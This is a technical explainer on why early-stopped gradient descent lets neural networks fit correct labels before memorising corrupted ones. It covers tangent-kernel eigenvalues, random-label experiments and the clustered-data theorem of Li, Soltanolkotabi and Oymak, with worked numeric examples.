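# Why early-stopped gradient descent can fit correct labels without memorising corrupted ones

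## Corrupted labels, overparameterised networks and early stopping

Early stopping means ending a machine-learning model's training before it fits its training data as closely as it could. It is one of the standard defences against overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on new data. When some of the training labels are wrong, early stopping can also let a neural network fit the correct labels without memorising the wrong ones.

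Suppose someone labels several thousand photographs of cats and dogs, gets one in ten wrong, and trains a network with a few million adjustable weights on the result. After a short run, the network will often predict "cat" for a photograph of a cat even if that photograph is labelled "dog". After a long run on the same data, it predicts "dog". *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise* (Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak, 2019) describes much the same puzzle. The network has the capacity to fit any labels, even pure noise, yet in its first training steps it fits the correct labels and barely fits the corrupted ones.

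### Labels, losses and the end of training

A training example consists of an input x, such as an image, and a label y. A network is a function f(x) whose output depends on its weights. With two classes, the labels are usually +1 and −1, and the sign of the output is the prediction. With more classes, the network has one output for each, and the prediction is the class with the largest output.

A clean label agrees with the true class of its input. A corrupted label has been changed to another class, and the noise rate is the fraction of training labels that are corrupted. Many experimenters corrupt data by drawing new labels at random from all the classes. Some of these labels are correct by chance, so the noise rate is lower than the fraction of labels redrawn. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) gives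 the noise rate as ρ(N − 1)/N on average when a fraction ρ of examples gets a random label from N classes. Random labels on 40% of a ten-class dataset therefore give a noise rate of 36%. With two classes the gap is much larger, because half of the random labels are correct.

Training lowers a loss, which measures how badly the outputs match the labels. Squared loss is half the sum of (y − f(x))² over the training set. It reaches zero when every output equals its label, and it penalises outputs that overshoot the label. Logistic loss, for labels of ±1, is the sum of log(1 + exp(−y f(x))). It falls as an output moves further to the correct side but never reaches zero. Under squared loss, a single example's effect on the weights grows in proportion to its error. Under logistic loss, that effect approaches a fixed limit as the example becomes more badly misclassified.

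Gradient descent computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats. The size of each move depends on a constant η, called the step size. Theorists often let η shrink towards zero and treat training as a smooth flow in time, which changes little in what follows.

A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit every training label exactly, whatever the labels are. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023) point out in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* that a model may have more parameters than training examples and still be unable to fit them, for instance if its output depends on only a few of those parameters. When a network is overparameterised, many settings of its weights fit the data perfectly. Fitting every training label exactly, including the corrupted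 ones, is called interpolation. In practice, experimenters need a threshold for this, and Baygorrea and Gomes use 99.9% of the training labels.

Here, a network memorises a corrupted label if it predicts that label on the training example that carries it. An interpolating network has memorised every corrupted label. That does not by itself determine its test error, which is the error on new inputs judged by their true labels.

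### The residual, and why some of it shrinks first

Algebra shows why the stopping time can matter so much. The argument is exact for models that are linear in their weights and trained on squared loss, even if they are very complicated functions of their input.

Let y be the list of n training labels, u the list of the model's outputs on the n training inputs, and r = y − u the residual. Let J be the matrix whose i-th row is the gradient of the i-th output, meaning the amount by which that output would change per unit change in each weight. One step of gradient descent changes the weights by ηJᵀr. The outputs therefore change by J times that amount, or ηJJᵀr. With K = JJᵀ, the new residual is r − ηKr, which is (I − ηK)r, where I is the identity matrix. After t steps,

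rₜ = (I − ηK)ᵗ r₀.

The matrix K is the tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced for neural networks in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. Its entry for two training examples is the inner product of their gradients, which serves as a measure of similarity. If the entry is large, changing the weights to correct the output on one example also moves the output on the other in the same direction.

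The formula is easier to interpret if we split the residual along the eigenvectors of K. Each eigenvector is a pattern of errors across the training set that K only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. Because K is symmetric, any residual is a sum of such patterns, and gradient descent multiplies each one by 1 − ηλ at every step (with η small enough that all these factors lie between 0 and 1). Reducing a pattern to about a third of its size takes roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, so a pattern whose eigenvalue is a hundred times smaller takes a hundred times as long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if an eigenvalue is zero, the model can never correct that part of the residual.

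Gradient descent fits the labels faster along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues than along those with small ones. The stopping time therefore determines which directions the model has fitted, which is why statisticians describe early stopping as a spectral filter.

A small example shows what this does to a wrong label. Take five similar inputs that all belong to class +1, with one label corrupted to −1. Let K have 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 everywhere else, so that each example is nearly as similar to the others as to itself. The pattern in which all five errors are equal has eigenvalue 4.6. Every pattern in which the errors sum to zero has eigenvalue 0.1. The labels average 0.6, so the label vector is a fast part, 0.6 on every example, plus a slow part, 0.4 on each clean example and −1.6 on the corrupted one. With η = 0.2 the fast part of the residual shrinks by a factor of 0.08 per step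 and the slow part by 0.98. Starting from outputs of zero, the model produces:

| Steps | Output on each clean example | Output on the corrupted example | Output on a new input, similarity 0.9 to all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| 24 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.59 |
| 200 | 0.99 | −0.97 | 0.59 |

For the first 23 steps, the model predicts +1 on the example whose label is −1. It has fitted the group's average label, which is positive because four of the five labels are +1, without ever identifying the −1 label as wrong. From step 24, it predicts the corrupted label.

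The corruption did have an early effect, though, because it pulled the group's average down from 1 to 0.6. Had three of the five labels been wrong, the average would have been −0.2, and the early predictions would have been wrong on all five examples.

Li and colleagues apply the same reasoning to whole datasets. They write the residual as the sum of a clean part (true labels minus outputs) and the label corruption (observed labels minus true labels). If the clean part lies mostly in fast directions and the corruption mostly in slow ones, then for part of training the model has fitted the clean part but very little of the corruption.

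We are assuming that the two parts of the data do lie that way. This is plausible because true labels tend to agree among inputs that K measures as similar, while random corruption varies from one example to the next regardless of similarity. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (2023) analyses an idealised kernel with one level of similarity within classes and a lower one between them. With this kernel, the overall mean of the residual vanishes first, then the class means, and last the part specific to each example. Jacot and colleagues had already suggested early stopping on similar grounds, since low-eigenvalue directions are typically noisier. But errors that depend on the inputs, such as always labelling one breed of dog as a wolf, can lie in fast directions. A rare but genuine pattern can also lie in a slow direction, in which case stopping early loses it.

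### Lazy training and feature learning

A neural network is not linear in its weights, so its tangent kernel can change as it trains. In lazy training, the weights move so little that the kernel stays nearly fixed. The network then behaves like its linearisation at the starting point, and the formula above is a good approximation. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel becomes constant in the limit of infinitely wide layers. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (2019), Lee, Xiao and colleagues extended the linear description to the path of the weights themselves. This description also holds for other losses, such as logistic loss, but only squared loss gives the simple closed formula.

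Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) proved in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* that, for a finite-width network with one hidden layer, the length of the residual stays within any chosen tolerance of the formula's value at every step. The proof requires the number of hidden units to grow at least as the seventh power of the number of training examples, which is far more units than any practical network has.

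Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace lazy training to scale rather than width. If a model's output is multiplied by a large constant and starts near zero, a tiny movement of the weights is enough to fit the labels, so the gradients hardly change during training. Almost any smooth model can train lazily when scaled this way. Starting from small weights tends to produce feature learning instead, in which the weights move enough to change what the network responds to. The kernel then changes during training in response to the labels, including the corrupted ones, and a direction that was slow at the start may become fast. The formula still describes a short stretch of training, but it no longer predicts the whole run from the starting point, so the order in which the network fits its labels needs a separate argument. Feature learning helps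 on some tasks and hurts on others, as *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* (2022) describes.

### Three separate questions

The common claim that early stopping "works" against label noise can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

Whether a network fits clean labels before corrupted ones is a question about the training set alone. Baygorrea and Gomes track this by measuring the fraction of corrupted examples on which the network predicts the corrupted label and the fraction on which it still predicts the true class. These fractions need not add up to one, because the network may predict a third class. A poor classifier will also match a few corrupted labels by accident, so a low memorised fraction does not show whether the network has memorised any. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports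 that networks learning modular arithmetic fit corrupted labels before clean ones.

Stopping before interpolation does not lower the test error in the five-example model above. The model fits the clean labels first and the corrupted label much later, but its output on the new input settles at 0.59 and stays there, correct throughout. Memorising the corrupted label changes the prediction on that example without affecting a typical new input. It would affect a new input almost identical to the corrupted example, so the increase in test error depends on how many test inputs fall that close to a mislabelled one. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, define the best stopping time as the time of lowest test error and allow it to be infinite, which happens when the error is lowest only at convergence. They distinguish this case from benign overfitting,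 where a model interpolates noisy labels and still has a test error close to the best possible. Such a model might have had a slightly lower or higher test error earlier in the same run.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová call the best stopping time an "oracle quantity" because locating it takes true labels for inputs outside the training set. The usual substitute is a validation set, a portion of the data kept out of training, but its labels normally come from the same flawed source. This need not matter if the noise is simple. Suppose each label is corrupted with probability ρ, regardless of the input, and replaced by one of the N − 1 wrong classes chosen uniformly at random. A network with true accuracy a will then agree with the noisy validation labels at a rate of (1 − ρ)a + ρ(1 − a)/(N − 1). As long as the true class remains the most common label within each class, this rate increases with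 a, so the two peak at the same time apart from sampling error. The argument fails if the errors depend on the input, because a network that has learned the labeller's mistakes will score well on validation labels that contain the same mistakes.

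## Networks trained on random labels: convergence fits any labelling

Early stopping can prevent a network from memorising corrupted labels only if gradient descent would otherwise fit them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) tested whether gradient descent can do this by training standard image classifiers on labels drawn at random. Before then, it was reasonable to suspect that training might never find the right weights, even if the network had enough of them to fit any labels in principle.

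### Training on random labels

Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes. They replaced every training label with a class drawn uniformly from all ten, which gives a noise rate of about 90%, and kept the training settings they had used for the true labels. The networks had between 24 and 35 weights per training image. Two of them, Inception and AlexNet, were small versions of well-known convolutional networks, which apply the same filters across the whole image.

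| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 9.8% | 85.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 99.8% | 9.9% | 76.1% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% | 10.5% | 52.4% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1.21 million | 99.3% | 10.6% | 50.5% |

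All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and then did no better than guessing on new images. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without retuning. Dropout, which disables random units during training, and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, are common safeguards against overfitting, but the network still fitted 91.2% with both switched on. The one exception was AlexNet with weight decay, which failed to converge on the random CIFAR-10 labels.

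Random labels took longer to fit than correct ones. The small Inception network's loss took longer to start falling, then fell quickly. Zhang and colleagues described the slowdown as "a small constant factor", while Arora and colleagues, discussing the same experiments, called convergence on random labels "much slower". The loss started falling sooner on images of pure noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggested that this is because noise images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit. This explanation is consistent with the kernel picture, in which conflicting labels on similar inputs lie in directions that gradient descent learns slowly.

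They also randomised only part of the CIFAR-10 labels, giving each image a random class with probability p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every p, but as p rose they converged more slowly and their final test error climbed steadily towards 90%. The networks had still learned something from the labels that remained correct.

The paper contains few results on early stopping, all for networks trained on the original labels. On ImageNet without explicit regularisation, test accuracy reached 63.2% during training but fell to 59.8% by the end. The 63.2% is the highest accuracy measured on the test set, so it overstates what someone choosing a stopping time in practice would get. On CIFAR-10, early stopping did not improve test accuracy.

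Zhang and colleagues mainly wanted to know why networks do well on new data. The classical explanation is that a model does about as well on new data as on its training data if it is too simple to fit arbitrary labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment rules this out because a model class that simple would have had a high training error on random labels, and these networks did not. The argument has held up well enough that the work reappeared in *Communications of the ACM* as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*.

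Later experiments suggest that fitting random labels involves more than rote learning. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), networks trained on randomly labelled CIFAR-10 images and then on fresh ones. The initial training sometimes helped with the second task and sometimes hurt, so the networks had learned something about the images themselves. Researchers still disagree about which parts of a network memorise, according to *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025).

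Test accuracy also depends on how the labels are drawn. Baygorrea and Gomes trained networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, after giving every image a wrong label. Test accuracy was 0.5%, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because a label that is always wrong still rules out one class for that image. When labels were drawn from all ten classes, including the correct one, accuracy was 10.1%.

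### Why a wide enough network always converges

Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can represent any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. Gradient descent might not find suitable weights, however, because the loss is not convex and training could get stuck. Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018) proved in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* that it does find them if the network has enough hidden units.

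The network has m hidden units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, then returns that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network multiplies each unit's result by a fixed random sign, adds up the results and divides by √m. Training minimises squared loss by changing only the hidden units' weights, although a similar proof covers training both layers. All input vectors have length 1, and the labels are bounded.

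As m grows, the tangent kernel at the random starting point approaches a fixed matrix, H. The entry of H for two inputs at an angle θ is cos θ (π − θ)/2π, so H depends only on the inputs. Du and colleagues show that its smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive as long as no two inputs are parallel, in which case the residual can shrink in every direction. The condition rules out, for example, two copies of one image with different labels, which no function could fit.

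Suppose that m is at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³) and the step size η is at most of order λ₀/n². Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the random starting weights, the residual after t steps satisfies

‖rₜ‖² ≤ (1 − ηλ₀/2)ᵗ ‖r₀‖².

The right-hand side goes to zero, so the network ends up fitting every label. If the kernel never changed, this would follow directly from the residual formula. The work lies in showing that it changes too little to matter:

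1. Each entry of the starting kernel is an average over m random units. With enough units, the kernel is close to H, and its smallest eigenvalue is at least 3λ₀/4.
2. The kernel depends on the weights only through which units are active on which inputs. If no unit's weights move further than a small radius R, of order δλ₀/n², few units switch on or off. The smallest eigenvalue then stays above λ₀/2.
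3. While it stays there, the residual shrinks exponentially, and so do the gradients. The total distance that any unit's weights can travel is therefore at most of order √n ‖r₀‖/(√m λ₀). The √m appears because each unit contributes only a small share of the output.
4. If m is large enough, this distance is smaller than R. The weights cannot leave the radius unless the kernel has already degraded, and the kernel cannot degrade unless the weights have already left. So neither happens.

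The width condition comes from requiring the distance in step 3 to be smaller than R. Since the squared length of the initial residual is of order n/δ, the width must be at least of order n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

This is lazy training in an extreme form. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 10²⁸, whereas Zhang and colleagues' network with one hidden layer had 512 hidden units. Du and colleagues used only basic probability inequalities and expected a finer analysis to reduce the required width. In their experiments on 1,000 random inputs with random labels, wider networks converged faster and their weights moved less, as the proof suggests. But the theorem does not explain why networks of ordinary size fit random labels.

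The convergence guarantee is also compatible with early stopping. The proof uses only the size of the labels, so the guarantee is the same for true, corrupted and random ones. The rate is a worst case, calculated as if the whole residual lay in the slowest direction, so it limits how long the network can take to fit everything but doesn't determine what it fits first. Li and colleagues make this point about all convergence proofs of this kind, which predict that gradient descent will eventually fit corrupted labels but provide no information about robustness to them.

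### Why true labels are faster to fit

Arora and colleagues studied the same kind of network. Their theorem, that a wide enough network starting from small weights closely follows the residual formula, replaces the worst-case bound with an estimate that depends on the labels:

‖rₜ‖² ≈ Σᵢ (1 − ηλᵢ)²ᵗ (vᵢ · y)²,

where the vᵢ are the eigenvectors of H and the λᵢ are their eigenvalues. The squared projection (vᵢ · y)² is the amount of the labelling that lies along direction i. For labels of ±1 these amounts always add up to n, so two labellings can differ in training speed only through how they spread that total over fast and slow directions.

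To see how real labels are spread across the fast and slow directions, they trained networks with 10,000 hidden units on two classes of MNIST and two of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each dataset. They compared the true labels, random labels of ±1 (half of them correct by chance), and worst-case labels built from the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. On both datasets the true labels lay largely in the fast directions, while the random labels were spread almost evenly over all directions. Training was fastest on the true labels and extremely slow on the worst-case ones. These networks were far narrower than the theorem requires, so the formula seems to be informative even at widths the proof doesn't cover.

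Random labels spread evenly because the eigenvectors depend only on the inputs, and a vector of independent random signs has an expected squared projection of exactly 1 on any fixed unit vector. The true labels, by contrast, lie in fast directions as an empirical fact about these images.

The experiment compares separate runs, each on a single labelling, so it does not directly cover a dataset that mixes clean and corrupted labels. Suppose we flip each of 10,000 labels of ±1 with probability 0.2. The resulting labels equal 0.6 times the true labels, which is the signal, plus noise that averages zero. The signal has a total squared length of 3,600 and the noise about 6,400, but the noise is spread evenly, at about 0.64 per direction. If 90% of the signal lies in the 100 directions that gradient descent fits fastest, those directions contain 3,240 of signal and only about 64 of noise.

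When a network has fitted just those 100 directions, its outputs average 0.54 towards the true class, with noise of typical size 0.08, so it will predict the true class on most of the corrupted examples. To memorise the corrupted labels, it has to fit many of the other 9,900 directions. The 90% is an invented figure, and the argument weakens if a dataset's true labels are less concentrated.

Arora and colleagues also used the projections to bound the test error of the converged network. The bound's main term, which can be calculated before training, is the square root of (2/n) Σᵢ (vᵢ · y)²/λᵢ. It is large when much of the labelling lies in slow directions. The term rose with the fraction of random labels and roughly followed the measured test error. However, they randomised the same fraction of the test labels, so they did not measure the error against the true classes.

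### Patterns first, then noise

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, looked for this order in ordinary networks before either theory existed. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, usually with two hidden layers of 4,096 units, and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. They replaced between 20% and 80% of the training labels with random ones. If they drew these from all ten classes, as Zhang and colleagues had, about 18% to 72% of the labels were wrong. In separate runs, they kept the labels and replaced images with noise.

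With random labels, accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it fitted the rest. Corrupting more labels lowered both the peak and the final accuracy, so stopping at the peak did not recover all the lost accuracy.

They backed this up with two further measurements. In the first, they trained a network for a single pass through the data, 100 times from different random starts. The network classified some real examples correctly almost every time and others wrongly almost every time, which suggests that the easy ones share patterns it learns quickly. When the images were noise, the differences between examples were about what chance would produce. In the second, they measured the fraction of held-out images whose predicted class they could change by altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 255. This fraction rose sharply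 as the network moved from fitting real patterns to fitting noise, a sign that its decision boundaries were becoming more complex.

They also found that dropout could slow the fitting of random labels considerably without lowering accuracy on real data. This is compatible with the earlier ImageNet result, where dropout failed to prevent memorisation, because slowing memorisation is a weaker effect than preventing it. Experimenters can therefore partly control the gap between learning and memorising.

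The main finding rests on accuracy curves for whole datasets, and Arpit and colleagues did not follow the predictions on the corrupted examples themselves. Baygorrea and Gomes did so on MNIST, using a smaller fully connected network and corrupted labels that were always wrong. Their averages over ten runs at each noise rate are:

| Noise rate | Corrupted examples given their true class at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Average epoch of best accuracy | Epoch by which half the corrupted labels were memorised | Test accuracy at epoch 200 |
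| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 96.3% | 97.3% | 5.6 | 18 | 85.5% |
| 40% | 95.7% | 96.5% | 4.9 | 20 | 65.9% |
| 60% | 93.8% | 94.8% | 4.1 | 21 | 43.0% |
| 80% | 82.8% | 86.3% | 3.1 | 23 | 20.0% |

After 5 epochs, or passes through the training data, the networks had memorised at most 3% of the corrupted labels, and by epoch 200 they had memorised 96% to 98%. The true label was still the most common one at 80% noise, which helps explain the result at that level. Among images of a given class, 20% had the true label, and each of the nine wrong labels appeared on only about 9%.

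Arpit and colleagues could not explain why networks learn real patterns first. They called these patterns "simple", but their measure of complexity describes a network that has already learned something and does not predict what it will learn next. They suspected that the layered structure of deep networks was part of the answer, and argued that a network's capacity has to be understood relative to its data. On MNIST, noisier training sets needed larger networks for the best held-out accuracy, contrary to the usual advice to use a smaller model when data are noisy. They guessed that a larger network can fit the noise without disturbing what it has learned from the real data, but random labels on CIFAR-10 did not show the same relationship between noise and network size.

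For very wide networks, the projections that Arora and colleagues measured let us define a simple labelling as one that lies in the fast directions of the kernel. Whether this also explains the results of Arpit and colleagues depends on how much their networks' kernels changed during training, which they did not measure.

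## Clustered inputs and one hidden layer: the theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak

In the experiments above, networks fitted clean labels before corrupted ones, but the measurements do not explain why a network should assign a mislabelled example its true class. Li and colleagues proved that when the inputs form tight clusters, the network does this at a definite point in training. A mislabelled input is then nearly identical to many inputs with the correct label. To give it a different output, the network has to magnify a tiny difference between inputs, and gradient descent takes a long time to do that.

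### The data and the network

Each input is a d-dimensional vector of length 1. The n training inputs fall into K clusters of roughly equal size, and every input lies within a distance ε₀ of its cluster's centre. (From here on, K is the number of clusters and JJᵀ is the tangent kernel.) All inputs in a cluster have the same true class, but a class can contain several clusters. In the plane, for example, one class could have centres at (0, 1) and (0, −1) and the other at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so that no straight line separates the classes. Clusters from different classes have centres at least 2ε₀ apart.

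Each class's label is a single number between −1 and 1, and the labels of any two classes differ by at least δ. The network predicts the class whose label is nearest to its output. With two classes labelled ±1, δ is 2.

At most a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster are corrupted. An adversary could choose which labels to change and what to change them to, as long as no cluster exceeds this limit. If someone mislabels every example in one of 20 equal clusters, the overall noise rate is only 5%, but ρ is 1.

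The network has one hidden layer of m units. Half of the output weights are fixed at 1/√m and the other half at −1/√m. The hidden weights W start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and gradient descent adjusts them to reduce squared loss. The activation function must be smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly cover the units that Du and colleagues analysed, which have a sharp corner at zero.

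### Conditions and guarantee

Two properties of the cluster centres determine how hard the problem is. The first is ‖C‖, the largest singular value of the matrix C whose rows are the centres. ‖C‖² is 1 if the centres are perpendicular and approaches K if they nearly coincide. The second is λ(C), the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel that an infinitely wide network would have on the K centres. λ(C) is close to zero if the network can hardly distinguish two centres, and roughly constant if the centres are random directions.

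Leaving out logarithms and constants that depend only on the hidden units, the main theorem has these conditions:

- **Noise:** ρ is at most δ/8.
- **Cluster radius:** ε₀ is at most of order δλ(C)²/K².
- **Width:** m is at least of order K²‖C‖⁴/λ(C)⁴.
- **Step size:** η is of order K/(n‖C‖²).

After T steps, with T of order ‖C‖²/λ(C), the network predicts the true class of every input within ε₀ of a cluster centre. This holds with probability at least 1 − 3/K¹⁰⁰ − K exp(−100d) over the random starting weights, and it applies to all the training examples, including the corrupted ones. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, described the result as a guarantee on the training data only, but the July 2019 version of the theorem also covers new inputs from the same clusters.

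For two classes labelled ±1, the noise condition allows up to 25% of each cluster's labels to be wrong. This limit falls quickly as classes are added, because all their labels have to fit between −1 and 1. Ten evenly spaced classes have δ = 2/9, so ρ can be at most 2.8%.

This happens largely because the label is a single number. Suppose there are three classes labelled −1, 0 and 1, and a cluster from class 1 has 30% of its labels changed to −1. The average label is 0.4, which is closer to 0 than to 1, so a network that fits the average predicts class 0, even though no example in the cluster has that label. With a separate output for each class, the network would predict the true class by a wide margin, because 70% of the labels are still correct.

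The required width does not grow with the number of training examples n, except through the sixth power of a logarithm, because the network only has to be large enough to fit the K cluster centres. By contrast, the convergence theorem of Du and colleagues needed a width of order n⁶. For a very large dataset, a network of the minimum width could have fewer weights than there are examples. It would then be unable to fit every label, and early stopping would have little memorisation to prevent. But the theorem also applies to every wider network, including overparameterised ones.

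The stopping time is short, at most of order K steps when λ(C) is roughly constant, ignoring another logarithm. The theorem proves that a good stopping time exists, but that time depends on λ(C) and on unspecified constants, so the theorem can't be used to calculate a number of epochs.

### Splitting the residual

The proof uses the earlier split of the residual into a clean part and the corruption. The Jacobian J, the matrix of output gradients, determines how fast each part shrinks. Its singular values are the square roots of the tangent kernel's eigenvalues, so the residual shrinks faster along directions with larger singular values.

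Li and colleagues first solve the case ε₀ = 0, where all the inputs in a cluster are identical:

1. Identical inputs have identical gradients. If a pattern of errors sums to zero within every cluster, its effects on the weights cancel, and gradient descent cannot reduce it at all. The patterns that gradient descent can reduce are the ones that are constant within each cluster, and there are K independent patterns of this kind.
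2. The clean part lies entirely in those K directions, since a cluster's examples have the same true label and the same output.
3. The corruption lies mostly outside them. Only its average within each cluster is in a fast direction. Each wrong label is off by at most 2, and at most a fraction ρ are wrong, so this average is at most 2ρ.
4. In the fast directions, the kernel's eigenvalues are at least of order nλ(C)/K. Multiplying by the step size gives λ(C)/‖C‖², so the residual in these directions shrinks substantially every ‖C‖²/λ(C) steps. That is where the stopping time comes from.
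5. Once the remaining error in the fast directions is below 2ρ, every output is within 4ρ of its true label. The nearest label is the correct one if 4ρ is less than half the gap between classes, which gives the condition ρ ≤ δ/8.

As in the proof by Du and colleagues, the width condition keeps the weights close enough to their starting values for these eigenvalues to persist throughout training.

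The 4ρ is twice as large as it needs to be, because the fast part of the error keeps shrinking if training continues. For labels of ±1, the average label in a cluster from class +1 is 1 − 2ρ, which is positive for any ρ below one half. The mechanism therefore still works when ρ is well above the 25% that the theorem guarantees, and fails when correct labels are no longer the majority in a cluster.

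If the inputs within each cluster are identical, early stopping is unnecessary. The network must give them the same output, so it can never fit two different labels among them, and the guarantee holds at every later step. Early stopping matters only because the inputs in a real cluster differ slightly.

To cover this case, Li and colleagues compare two training runs that start from the same weights. One uses the real inputs, and the other replaces each input with its cluster's centre. The difference between the two networks' outputs grows at most in proportion to ε₀ and the number of steps. If ε₀ is small enough, the difference is still below δ/4 when the second network has fitted the cluster averages, so the first network also predicts the true classes. For somewhat wider clusters, a weaker version of the result bounds the fraction of misclassified training examples by a multiple of ε₀K/(δλ(C)),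 up to logarithms.

The comparison stops holding if training continues for too long, but this does not prove that the network starts memorising then. The evidence for later memorisation comes from the convergence theorems and from how slowly the error shrinks along the remaining directions. Spreading the inputs over a radius ε₀ changes the Jacobian by at most a multiple of ε₀√n. The slow eigenvalues are therefore at most of order nε₀², compared with at least nλ(C)/K for the fast ones. If this bound is close to the true value, halving the cluster radius makes the corruption at least four times slower to fit.

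### A cluster of ten

Suppose ten inputs from class +1 form one cluster, and two of them are mislabelled −1. Let the kernel matrix be 1 on the diagonal and 0.99 everywhere else. Its eigenvalue is 9.91 in the direction where all ten errors are equal, and 0.01 in the nine remaining orthogonal directions, where the errors sum to zero.

The average label is 0.6. Each clean label is 0.4 above the average and each corrupted label is 1.6 below it. If training is a smooth flow in time t and all outputs start at zero, the output on a corrupted example is

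0.6(1 − exp(−9.91t)) − 1.6(1 − exp(−0.01t)).

The first term is the cluster's average label, and the model has fitted 99% of it by t = 0.46. The second is the part specific to the corrupted label, and it does not outweigh the first until about t = 47. Between those times, which differ by a factor of about 100, the model predicts +1 on all ten examples.

As in the earlier example with five inputs, memorisation does not change the prediction for a new input that is equally similar to all ten inputs in the cluster. If that similarity is 0.99, the prediction rises to about 0.6 and stays there even at convergence, because the private errors sum to zero and their effects on the prediction cancel.

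A new input much closer to one of the corrupted examples does eventually get the wrong label. If its similarity to that example is 0.999 and its similarity to the other nine is 0.99, its output turns negative at about t = 54 and ends at −0.84. In high dimensions, random points in a cluster tend to be about equally far apart, so few test inputs would be that close to a particular training example.

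The long interval between fitting and memorising depends on the inputs being very similar. The same calculation for looser clusters gives:

| Similarity within the cluster | Shared eigenvalue | Private eigenvalue | Time to fit 99% of the average | Time when the corrupted predictions turn negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 9.91 | 0.01 | 0.46 | 47 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 | 0.1 | 0.51 | 4.7 |
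| 0.5 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 2.4 | Negative from the start |

At a similarity s of 0.5, the two events happen almost at the same time. At 0.1, the model never predicts the true class on the corrupted examples. When training begins, a corrupted example's own label pushes its output down with strength 1. The eight clean labels each push it up with strength s, and the other corrupted label pushes it down with strength s. The output rises only if 7s is greater than 1, so s must exceed about 0.14.

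In *Benign Overfitting and Grokking in ReLU Networks for XOR Cluster Data*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed clusters so spread out that this effect decides the outcome. Their data have two classes with two clusters each, arranged like the four centres in the plane described above. But the inputs have so many dimensions and so much random variation that even inputs from the same cluster are almost perpendicular. They trained a network with one hidden layer on logistic loss, with a small constant fraction of the labels flipped.

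Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the network fits every training label after a single step, including the flipped ones, while its predictions on new inputs are close to random guessing. Later in training it still fits all the labels, but its test error is close to zero, so stopping after the first step would be about the worst choice. Earlier work had shown early stopping succeeding on the same kind of data. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to that work's cluster centres being farther apart relative to the noise. A dataset can therefore have clear clusters without the close resemblance between examples in a cluster that the theorem of Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak requires.

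### How far the weights have to move

Li and colleagues also related memorisation to how far the weights move from their random starting point. Suppose two inputs are at most ε₀ apart and a network gives them outputs that differ by at least δ. They proved that, with high probability and apart from a small correction, its weights must have moved a distance of at least order δ/ε₀. The result assumes that the number of hidden units is at least proportional to d and that the weights have moved no further than a multiple of √m.

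At the start of training, the outputs on two such inputs differ by an amount of order ε₀. Moving the weights by a distance D changes that difference by at most a multiple of ε₀D. For the outputs to differ by δ, D must therefore be at least of order δ/ε₀, whichever training algorithm is used.

This bound applies even if only one label in a cluster is corrupted. The distance grows when more labels are corrupted. For clusters with Gaussian spread, a related bound is of order √(ρn/K) δ/ε₀, where ρn/K is roughly the number of corrupted labels per cluster and is assumed to be at most the input dimension d. The distance needed to fit the clean labels is only of order √(K/λ(C)) when the clusters are tight, and it does not depend on how many labels are corrupted.

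How long memorisation takes depends on how fast the weights move as well as how far. Li and colleagues state in the published abstract that memorisation takes many more iterations. Slow directions explain why, because changing the outputs along them requires a large movement of the weights, but the gradient is small, so the weights move slowly.

Both effects appear in the cluster of ten. If the model is linear in its weights, the weights have moved a distance of 0.6 by t = 0.46, when the model has fitted the average label. The distance grows to 9.5 by t = 47, when the corrupted predictions turn negative, and to 25 at convergence.

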